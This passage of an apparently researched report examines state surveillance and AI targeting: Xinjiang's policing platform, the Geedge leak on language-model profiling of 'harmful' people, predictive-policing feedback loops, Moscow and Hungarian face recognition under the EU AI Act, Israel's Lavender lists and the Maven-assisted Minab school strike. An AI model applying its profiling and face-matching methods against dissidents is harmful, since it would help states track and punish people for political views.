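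The leaders who ran the platform also decided whom it should find, so this was not drift in the ordinary sense. Human Rights Watch argues, however, that they broke China's own laws. Police needed a warrant to search a person and could track only suspects in specific criminal cases. Using WhatsApp or staying abroad for a long time was not a crime. But no independent court enforced those limits, and residents had no formal way to see or correct their records.

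The software influenced who was detained. It reduced a population of millions to a list and attached labels to each person on it. The command told prefectures to choose between criminal detention, "education and training", interrogation and monitoring according to the number and weight of a person's labels. People could be treated more harshly if they belonged to a group whose other members had labels. But Party leaders decided that labels could justify detention, and Zhu ordered officials to act on the lists. They also made exceptions. A public official whose case turned out to be in order could clear it up with their employer and write a guarantee. The bulletin includes no such option for farmers or shopkeepers.

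There is less evidence that quotas drove the detentions. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and officials judged disloyal during the campaign could be detained themselves. The command wanted to send data to the prefectures "quantitatively" and track what they did with it. All this pressured officials to produce results, but neither the June 25 bulletin nor the Kuai Ya bulletin specifies how many people to detain.

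### Geedge and the Mesa Lab

The chief scientist of the company Geedge is Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's national internet censorship system. Geedge recruited much of its technical staff from the Mesa Lab, a research group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 11 September 2025, internal files from Geedge and the lab appeared online. Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, puts the total at about 600 gigabytes. Some 500 gigabytes are an archive of software packages, and the rest includes documents, work tickets and source code. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted nearly seven million domain names from the files for research on censorship.

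The company's existing products censor and monitor internet traffic. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, describes a device that telecom companies can install to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's traffic. Other software lets security agencies find VPN users and set new rules for blocking or monitoring them. InterSecLab, a research group that spent months on the files, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one other country it could not identify. In Myanmar, Geedge helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The company was also building systems for Xinjiang. Minutes of a 2024 meeting in Urumqi, reported by Probe International (2025), describe suppressing tools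 for evading censorship as part of counterterrorism.

*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a more ambitious project, which researchers at Vanderbilt University found in the minutes and progress reports. Geedge's teams explored using language models to combine location histories, social ties, browsing records and other intercepted data. They wanted to link people's movements to their online activity in real time and build profiles of individuals described in the documents as "harmful". The profiles would help the authorities anticipate what those people might do next, and with whom.

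The Xinjiang platform flagged specific events, such as a phone that disappeared from the network, and someone had to write a rule for each. A language model could compare whole histories without a separate rule for every pattern. It could flag, for instance, a person who had started reading about a labour dispute, met two organisers and left their phone at home on the day of a march. Each fact might have an innocent explanation, and the model's conclusion would be much harder to check than a mismatch between a vehicle's driver and its registered owner.

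The documents show that Geedge intended to predict political risk, but not that it built a working system. The work "appears to be in the research stage", according to a report carried by Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. In early 2024 the company's researchers were using AI models to classify people and detect "harmful information", a phrase that Chinese officials often use for political dissent. Benson and Goldstein write that the system's current capabilities are unclear and that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hope. Neither account gives an error rate or names anyone the police detained because of a Geedge prediction.

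### The effect of chip controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, then sold China slower versions such as the A800, until the United States restricted those too a year later. In the 2024 files, Benson and Goldstein found researchers discussing "GPU limitations" and then shifting toward knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores people, places and accounts as points and known relationships as links. A program can use it to find two people who share an address, with far less computing power than a language model would need to read all their records. The researchers also looked for ways to get more performance from the A800s they already had.

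Benson and Goldstein infer that the controls slowed the project, and they use this finding to argue for stricter controls. The files contain evidence of a chip shortage, but its cause is less certain because Chinese demand for chips was also growing quickly. US officials told reporters that Geedge had enough processors for its existing products. The company would probably need more advanced chips than China can acquire only if it built the most ambitious version of the project, especially one that added intercepted phone calls or surveillance video.

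The export controls may matter less now than they did in 2024, the last year the leaked files cover. Washington approved sales of a more advanced chip, the H200, to selected Chinese companies. Beijing at first blocked the purchases to promote Chinese chips, but later began to let some large firms buy them, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Police departments have also been trying to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for other kinds of predictive policing. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to develop AI, because they deepen the dependence that motivates it. The controls might have set Geedge's researchers back a year or two and also led the government to put more money into domestic chips.

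### How police data can reinforce itself

Predictions from a system trained on police reports can reflect where police patrol rather than where crime occurs. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains this with an urn containing red balls for district A and blue balls for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The district with more balls receives more patrols, so the police find more crimes there and add more balls of its colour.

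Suppose people in districts A and B behave identically and half of all police visits produce a report. The file starts with 60 reports from A and 40 from B, only because officers used to spend more time in A. Officers now make 100 visits a month, divided in proportion to the reports on file. In the first month, 60 visits to A produce 30 reports and 40 visits to B produce 20, bringing the totals to 90 and 60. After a year, the totals are 420 and 280. The gap has grown from 20 reports to 140, although behaviour in the two districts never differed.

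A small real difference can grow as well. Suppose that visits produce a report 60% of the time in A and 50% in B, and that the police divide each month's visits according to the previous month's reports alone. They begin with 50 visits to each district, which produce 30 reports and 25. The ratio of visits between A and B then grows by a factor of 1.2 every month:

visits to A / visits to B after n months = (0.6 / 0.5)ⁿ = 1.2ⁿ

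After 12 months the ratio is about 8.9, so district A receives 90% of the visits. Someone reading the police file would think A was far more dangerous, even though an officer is only slightly more likely to find something there.

Ensign and colleagues proposed giving a report less weight if the police were already likely to visit the place it came from. In this example, dividing reports by visits gives the correct 60% and 50% every month, wherever officers go. An auditor could also have officers check some people at random and compare the results with those for people the system flagged. Both remedies help only if officers report something worth finding. In Xinjiang, officers recorded the use of WhatsApp, and a statistical correction would only have given a more accurate estimate of how many people used it.

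There is no evidence that engineers retrained the Xinjiang platform or Geedge's models in this way. Bulletin No. 14 tells officials to enter people they consider unreliable into the platform and to return the results of their checks as text and data, but does not say whether anyone used those results to change the rules. Suspicion could still spread without retraining, because the platform also flagged the relatives of people newly detained for endangering security. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nur recalled that his family's identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the police took him away.

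### Whether rulers are misled by their own data

An operator can lose control of a surveillance system if its results give leaders a false picture of the country. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that authoritarian governments are especially prone to this. Frightened citizens use coded language, leave their phones at home and pretend to be loyal, so models are trained on behaviour that hides their real views. Officials report few problems when their superiors want stability and many when they want vigilance. Companies that sell the software overstate its accuracy. A leader may then trust a precise-looking score more than an informer's report, even though both depend on people with reasons to mislead.

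Because dissidents are rare, changing the threshold for suspicion does not solve the problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between a low threshold, which angers innocent people by flagging them, and a high one, which misses opponents. Their main example is China's pandemic health code, a colour on each person's phone that determined whether they could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, demonstrations against the lockdowns broke out in several cities, and the government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks.

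The Henan case is good evidence that local officials will misuse a system for their own ends. The end of the lockdowns is weaker evidence that bad data misled the leadership, because economic strain also pushed Beijing to change course, as Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge. The police later detained or pressured some of the demonstrators, so the state could still punish people for protests it had failed to predict.

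Xinjiang's bulletins are a partial test of the claim that officials tell their superiors what they want to hear. Local authorities reported failures, including 5,508 people they could not detain and documents belonging to people who had died, and the command complained of "mediocre handling". But the published figures include no count of people flagged by mistake, and the command treated missing information as a sign of hidden danger. Its leaders could therefore learn that officers had failed to find people, but could not easily learn that the platform had flagged the wrong ones.

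There is also evidence that surveillance reduces unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition technology with records of protests, and found that local governments bought more of it after unrest. To separate cause from effect, the study used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually encourages protests led to fewer of them in places where the police had bought more of the technology. The study measured protests, not opinions, so its results are compatible with people hiding their views. The results also suggest that this concealment can suit a government, at least for a time, because people who hide their anger do not protest.

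Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule when the state already knows whom it is looking for. A police dashboard for tracking foreigners, which leaked in spring 2026, shows what this can look like. According to HRIC (2026), a group that campaigns for human rights in China, the dashboard appears to be a demonstration version but contains real people's data. It had recorded Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for The Telegraph, 78 times at a single intersection and included a graph of relationships for identifying her associates, neither of which required predicting what she thought.

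A government that needs accurate information to negotiate or make concessions will suffer if its citizens hide their views. But officials in southern Xinjiang could detain thousands of people in a week without knowing what any of them believed, and most of the errors harmed innocent people. In Iran, street cameras that detect women without headscarves did not stop women from defying the dress code or keep millions of people from joining protests in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by shooting protesters, in a crackdown that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

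## Facial recognition at protests in Moscow and Budapest, and European law

Moscow installed cameras for security, and its police use them to find known critics of the government in the metro. They have detained some of them on the way to a protest. The police need only a photograph of each critic on a watchlist, which is far less than the personal profiles that Geedge's researchers in China hoped to build. In 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition on people who attended banned Pride marches. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. Hungary is still a party to it and, as an EU member, must also follow the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

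### How face matching works

Face-recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the software on many photographs of the same people, until two pictures of one person give similar templates and pictures of different people do not. A common way to compare templates a and b is to multiply their matching numbers, add up the results and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

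similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical templates score 1, and the operator sets the threshold for a match.

Live matching checks the template of everyone who passes a camera against a watchlist within seconds. Retrospective matching starts from a saved picture, such as a photograph of a march on social media. The software looks for the same face in a large collection, for example passport photographs, to find the person's name, or in stored camera footage to find where else the face appeared.

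An official can make a live system search for protesters as well as fugitives by adding their photographs to the watchlist. The software does not change, so an accuracy test would give the same result before and after. Even the manufacturer may not notice the change. Masri's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, a Reuters investigation from March 2023, quotes a spokesperson for NtechLab, one of Moscow's suppliers, as saying that customers manage the software independently. An executive at another supplier, VisionLabs, said he knew of no use of its technology in the metro beyond the city's recognition system and a scheme for paying fares by face. Yet Moscow's transport department had announced that Sfera, the metro's video analysis system, runs on VisionLabs technology. An inspector would have to examine the watchlist to discover the change, as with the NSA's alert list.

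A longer list also produces more mistakes. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and that a million passengers a day pass the cameras. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, each passenger has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alert, which makes about 1,000 false alerts a day. With 10,000 people on the list, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

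and the number of false alerts rises to about 10,000. If the police add protesters to a list of fugitives, they will also stop more passengers who have never attended a protest.

### Moscow's watchlist

When Moscow announced its face-recognition network in 2017, the city said the cameras would help law enforcement. A government decree on transport security that year required metro stations with the highest security rating to have video systems that could identify "target persons". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), more than 3,000 cameras had live face recognition by September 2017. Three years later, all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000. Russian law did not limit the kinds of people the police could search for, so they could use the network to identify protesters without a change in the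 rules.

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them after anti-government demonstrations in 2021. Several of the cases in Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* directly mention a face-recognition algorithm, and some describe comparing passport photographs with camera images. Courts upheld about 90% of the 153 convictions that defendants appealed. These records are strong evidence that the police used city cameras against protesters. They do not show how many cases involved face matching, because most mention only footage and the police did not have to record how they identified people.

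After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began detaining people before they could protest. OVD-Info, an independent group that monitors repression in Russia, counted at least 141 such detentions that year. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that more than half took place on two public holidays, 37 on 9 May and 43 on 12 June. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in Pushkin Square with an anti-war poster. A little over a week later, officers stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest and told him the cameras had flagged him because of his activism.

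Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, including a man taking his family to the theatre. All but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them, and seven said police told them the aim was to keep them from protesting. At least 12 signed a pledge not to protest or an acknowledgement that they had been warned. Police charged none of the 29 with an offence.

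The best evidence about the watchlist comes from the police. By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help, and OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) reproduces parts of the case papers. In one case, two officers testified that Sfera's operator had texted them when a woman entered a metro station, and that she was on the system's list for taking part in a rally. In another, the system had been searching for a man since 16:59 on 21 September 2022, the day Vladimir Putin announced a mass draft. Nine days later, an officer received a signal at about 19:44 and detained him on the platform at 19:46. Moscow's transport department refused to tell the court the legal status of the people on the lists, saying this could reveal technical details. In every case known to OVD-Info, the court of first instance found the detention lawful.

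The authorities have since used face recognition on other groups. Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024), who investigated leaked Kremlin documents, reported that it helped police arrest people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the head of a rights group, Civil Alliance of Russia, alleged that police had detained a 19-year-old client in the metro because he was contesting his draft order in court, and that about 20 other young men were being held at the same conscription centre in similar circumstances.

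In August 2026 police detained about 140 foreigners in a raid on the Moscow metro, according to Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*. The interior ministry credited "the newest technology" without explaining it, but its blurred footage shows officers checking face matches in an app. The detainees were on a "register of controlled persons". Since September 2025 foreigners in the Moscow region have had to send the ministry their location through a phone app. If their updates stop for more than three days, officials add them to the register without telling them, and police can then check for them using face matching. The raid targeted migrants rather than critics. RFE/RL (2026) reports that the ministry plans regular raids of this kind, including in other regions.

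There is less evidence about protesters in 2026. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* describes a pensioner in Astrakhan whom the authorities identified from surveillance footage after he wrote "No to War" on buildings. He received three years of restricted freedom. A 15-year-old in the Stavropol region received 70 hours of compulsory labour in June for writing Navalny's name on a bus stop. It is not clear whether face matching was used in either case. Police also have fewer protests at which to use it. Arrests at protests in 2025 fell to a third of the 2024 figure, according to OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026), which warns that this does not mean repression has eased.

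### Glukhin v. Russia

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. A police anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on a public channel of the messaging app Telegram. Nothing in the pictures identified him, but the unit had his name and address within two days. Police arrested him at a metro station on 30 August and, by his account, told him that the cameras had recognised him. Russian law requires advance notice of a one-person demonstration if it uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court ruled that the cardboard figure was such an object and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

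Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, since they had recorded only unspecified "operational-search activities". The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, based on how quickly they identified him, the lack of any other explanation and the Russian government's own reference to the decree on metro cameras. Without this inference, a state could defeat such complaints by keeping no records. The government also told the Court that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted persons. If that is true and the cameras found him, the metro system was searching for people who were not officially wanted.

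The Court then considered whether Russia had justified the intrusion into Glukhin's private life. Article 8 of the Convention requires such a measure to have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". The judges found some basis in Russian law but had strong doubts about its quality, because it allowed the use of biometric data in connection with any court proceedings and set no limits on the purpose or the people targeted. They decided the case on necessity. They held that live face recognition requires the highest level of justification, and that data about someone's part in a peaceful protest deserves extra protection because it reveals political opinions. Russia could cite only a minor, non-criminal offence, and nobody claimed that Glukhin had endangered anyone. The Court unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and free expression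 and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

*Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, by Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, describes Glukhin v. Russia as the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights. The judgment treats the technology as highly intrusive but does not rule it out (Cocito, 2024, *Glukhin v. Russia*), so other governments could keep their cameras and write more detailed rules for them. Better rules alone would not have won Russia the case, however, because the judges found the search for a peaceful demonstrator unnecessary even assuming it was lawful.

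The judgment has not protected anyone in Moscow. Russia stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022 and refuses to carry out its rulings. The Court can still hear complaints about events before 16 September 2022. These include the holiday detentions of that May and June, but not the detentions that followed the draft announcement.

### Hungary's law against Pride

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party had a large majority, took a single day to pass changes to the country's laws on assembly, minor offences and face recognition. The changes effectively banned Pride marches in the name of child protection and made attending a banned march an infraction, which is less serious than a crime. Participants faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500) and could not do community service instead, as bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke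 flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament* reports.

Hungarian police could previously use face recognition only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence. Civic Space Watch's *Hungary* explains that the new law extended it to every infraction, including jaywalking. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, objected that police could now use it for infractions "irrespective of gravity or type". The European Court of Human Rights had criticised Russian law for the same defect less than two years earlier.

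Hungary's legislature itself removed the limits it had set on face recognition, so this was not drift. Moscow's police could add protesters to a list without public notice, but Hungarians could read in advance what their government planned and organise against it. More than 100,000 people joined the banned march in Budapest that June, one of the largest demonstrations against Orbán since he took office in 2010. The city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had helped organise it as a municipal event to try to get around the ban.

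It is less clear how the police used their new power. ECNL, a group that works on civil society law, reports in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* that people saw face-recognition vans at the 2025 Pride events in Budapest and Pécs. The vans' presence does not prove that police matched anyone's face or fined anyone as a result. The authorities did act against organisers, whom they could identify without cameras. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026).

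The European Commission, which enforces EU law against member states, said it would examine Hungary's plan. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that a spokesperson said the plan's legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police matched faces live or afterwards. More than 40 organisations urged the Commission to investigate, but a year later ECNL still described the use of face recognition in Hungary as unchallenged.

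Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Nine days later the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted content about homosexuality and gender change. At the end of May the police approved that year's Pride march, according to the Washington Blade's *Hungarian authorities lift Budapest Pride ban* (2026). Infobae's *Un año después de la prohibición de Orbán* (2026) noted that the power to use facial recognition to identify participants was still in force.

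On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the restrictions on "portrayal" and "promotion" from the 2021 law, as Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) reports. The government's bill dealt with child protection, media, advertising and education. Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had warned in September that it left the restrictions in the assembly law untouched. The face-recognition power therefore also appears to have survived. For now, Pride organisers depend on the police being willing to approve their marches, although Tisza has the two-thirds majority needed to repeal all of the 2025 changes.

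### What the AI Act prohibits, and when

Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI, began to apply on 2 February 2025, six weeks before Hungary passed its law. It bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, national law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it first.

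Attending a banned march fits none of the exceptions. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, called Hungary's plan a clear breach, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ surveillance*. The Act treats a search as live if there is only a short delay, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. But Article 5 would not apply if officers searched their footage days later.

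Article 26(10) covers such retrospective searches. It forbids police to run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. It also requires a judge or another authority to approve a search within 48 hours, except when police are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. Searching footage for everyone who marched would break this rule, since marching was only an infraction. But the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include this rule. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the requirements were due to start (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

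| Provision | Effect on police | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(h) | Bans most live face recognition in public | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(d) | Bans predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 26(10) | Restricts retrospective searches | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14(5) | Requires two people to confirm a match | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

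Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until two trained people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border agencies if they consider the check disproportionate. Two reviewers would catch some mistaken matches, but they would have confirmed the one that led police to Chernyshov, because it was correct.

The ban on crime prediction has a similar gap, because it covers only systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. It would rule out an EU version of the Xinjiang platform that predicted crimes from a resident's habits alone. But an agency could argue that the ban doesn't cover its system if the risk score also reflected an officer's report or an old arrest. The ban also would not apply to a watchlist of people who have protested before, because such a list does not assess their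 risk of committing a crime.

Other rules apply to retrospective searches until December 2027. A 2016 EU directive on police data lets police use biometric data to identify people only where "strictly necessary". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised in 2023 that laws on police face recognition should exclude petty crime. The Glukhin judgment quotes both texts. Hungary's 2025 law was hard to reconcile with either, but enforcement is slow. In 2022 the Commission sued Hungary over its 2021 law, and it won in 2026, after voters had removed the government that passed the law.

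### The national-security exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Under Article 2(3), this exclusion applies regardless of the type of organisation, so it can cover a police force or a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency.

Supporters of the exemption can argue that the EU had no authority to regulate intelligence services, because its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and that governments might have rejected an Act that tried to. They can also argue that documenting and registering systems, as the Act requires for many of them, could reveal whom a spy agency is able to find. Intelligence services are still subject to national courts and to the European Convention on Human Rights. The exemption covers only systems used exclusively for national security, so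 a camera network that police also use for ordinary crime stays within the Act.

The main objection is that the government makes the first decision about what counts as national security. When Moscow's anti-extremism police requested more footage of Glukhin, they said they were combating extremism at mass public events, although he had demonstrated alone with a piece of cardboard. In Hungary, an EU member, Orbán's government created a Sovereignty Protection Office with broad powers to investigate journalists and civil society groups that received foreign money. In July 2025 the office said it had identified 1,479 Hungarian recipients of EU project funding and was monitoring about 500 of them for alleged "political activity", according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Hungary* (2026). A government that regards such groups as a threat to the state could easily describe a watchlist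 of their members as a security measure. Outsiders would struggle to disprove that claim, because systems excluded from the Act do not have to appear in its registers.

In a 2020 case brought by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The treaty gives the EU good reason not to supervise spies, but it does not require anyone to accept a government's word that a search for protesters is a security operation. The national security exclusion would be safer if an independent judge had to confirm a system's purpose before it was used. As the law stands, someone must first learn of the system and then challenge it in court.

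The Council of Europe, the 46-country body to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, but on the understanding that they respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, a condition missing from the AI Act's exclusion. The convention is weaker in other ways, because it leaves out national defence altogether, does not specifically ban live face recognition and has no court of its own. A protester whose government ignored the condition would have to go to a national court and then to the European Court of Human Rights. There the government could cite national security as the aim of its surveillance, but it would still have to show that the surveillance was necessary.

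## Lavender and human review of machine-made target lists

Israel went to war in Gaza in October 2023, after fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the territory, killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Six Israeli intelligence officers later alleged that a system called Lavender had proposed tens of thousands of Palestinians as targets for assassination and that people approved its proposals within seconds. Lavender is the best-described case of software proposing people as lethal targets, though it was used against an outside enemy and the officers did not allege that it picked people for their opinions. Somebody still had to define the enemy first. Hamas ran ministries and a police force as well as a military wing, so deciding whether a police officer on its payroll counted as a target was partly a political choice.

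### How Lavender reportedly chose people

The officers spoke anonymously to Abraham (2024) for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. They described software that used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. They said the software was a classifier that its developers had trained on data about known operatives.

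In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals-intelligence unit, published a book under his initials that recommended building such a machine. His examples of traits that could raise a person's score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These are all proxies, and war makes them less reliable because people who flee their homes also change addresses and borrow phones.

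An officer who had worked with the data scientists said the training labels were also loose, covering employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, such as civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Such labels would probably have raised the scores of other rescue workers too.

Officers then chose the score above which a person became a potential target. The list reached about 37,000 people at its peak, but one officer said that its length changed constantly with the definition of an operative. Another said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. If, for example, a lower threshold lengthened a list from 20,000 names to 37,000 and raised the share of mistakes from 5% to 10%, the number of people wrongly listed would rise from 1,000 to 3,700. About 16% of the 17,000 added names would be mistakes, compared with 10% of the whole list.

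The demand for names came from a change of policy. Before the war, the officers said, the army reserved the category of "human target", a person it could kill at home even with civilians nearby, for senior commanders. After 7 October it extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. Fortune (2024) and other outlets relayed the account the day after it appeared. The policy change was not drift if army leaders made it within their powers, but it was drift if officers lowered the cut-off on slow days without approval from above.

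### What the reviewers checked

About two weeks into the war, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists, according to the investigation. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the software had classified 90% of them correctly. From then on, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had flagged someone. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served as a "rubber stamp". He mainly confirmed that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

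If 10% of the 37,000 were mistakes, the list wrongly included 3,700 people. The time needed to review it would have been:

37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours

37,000 × 30 minutes = 18,500 hours

Ten reviewers working eight hours a day would finish the quick review in under three days, but would need about 231 days if they spent half an hour on each name. The quick review could catch a woman listed by mistake. It would have passed any man listed through the other mistakes the officers described, such as listing police officers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

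The 10% figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error would put the true share between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample also measured the list at only one cut-off, and a lower cut-off would probably have produced more mistakes. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

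The same list would look far more accurate if judged by its false-positive rate, because militants were a small share of the population. The 3,700 are about 0.16% of the roughly 2.27 million residents who were not correctly listed as militants.

A second system, which the officers called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted them when a listed man entered his family home. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. By their account, a strike on a man listed by mistake could also kill his whole family. The investigation does not establish how many of the 37,000 people listed the army attacked.

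### The Israeli military's denial

In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected the main claims. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions.

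In the statement, the IDF also disputed the claims about civilian deaths. It said commanders weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm, with no fixed allowance for any category of target, and do not attack if the harm would be excessive. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It argued that the law lets an army attack any member of an organised armed group, that its policy on this had not changed during the war, and that Hamas deliberately places fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools.

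The IDF's and the officers' accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. They may not contradict each other on human review, since the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. The Unit 8200 commander's book makes it more plausible that Lavender was a scoring machine, but does not prove it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

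In September of that year, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It warned that the tools could lead Israeli forces to break the laws of war, particularly the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. This finding supports the officers' concern about Lavender's data but does not confirm their numbers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Both sides agree that the database exists and holds intelligence on suspected operatives, but the figures of 37,000 names, 20 seconds and 10% are claims by unnamed officers.

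### Maven and the strike on a school in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran provides evidence about a slower, multi-stage form of human review. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Maven also used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Anthropic objects to Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

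One was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which a Tomahawk missile struck on 28 February. Estimates of the dead range from 156 to 182, most of them children. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance. The main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on a Pentagon inquiry.

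Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reportedly reviewed the target. More reviewers help only if they can discover different things. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one notices it is:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

If all five reviewers rely on the same outdated record, they may be no more likely to catch an error than one reviewer would be. In Minab, the reviewers all appear to have wrongly believed that the building was military.

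Officials have given reporters different explanations. Bloomberg's sources described high confidence in the target throughout the process. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites CNN's sources, who said that senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings in the targeting systems that some Iranian records were out of date, and that two of the commanders cited "expediency". The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-risk assessment team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team had examined the site.

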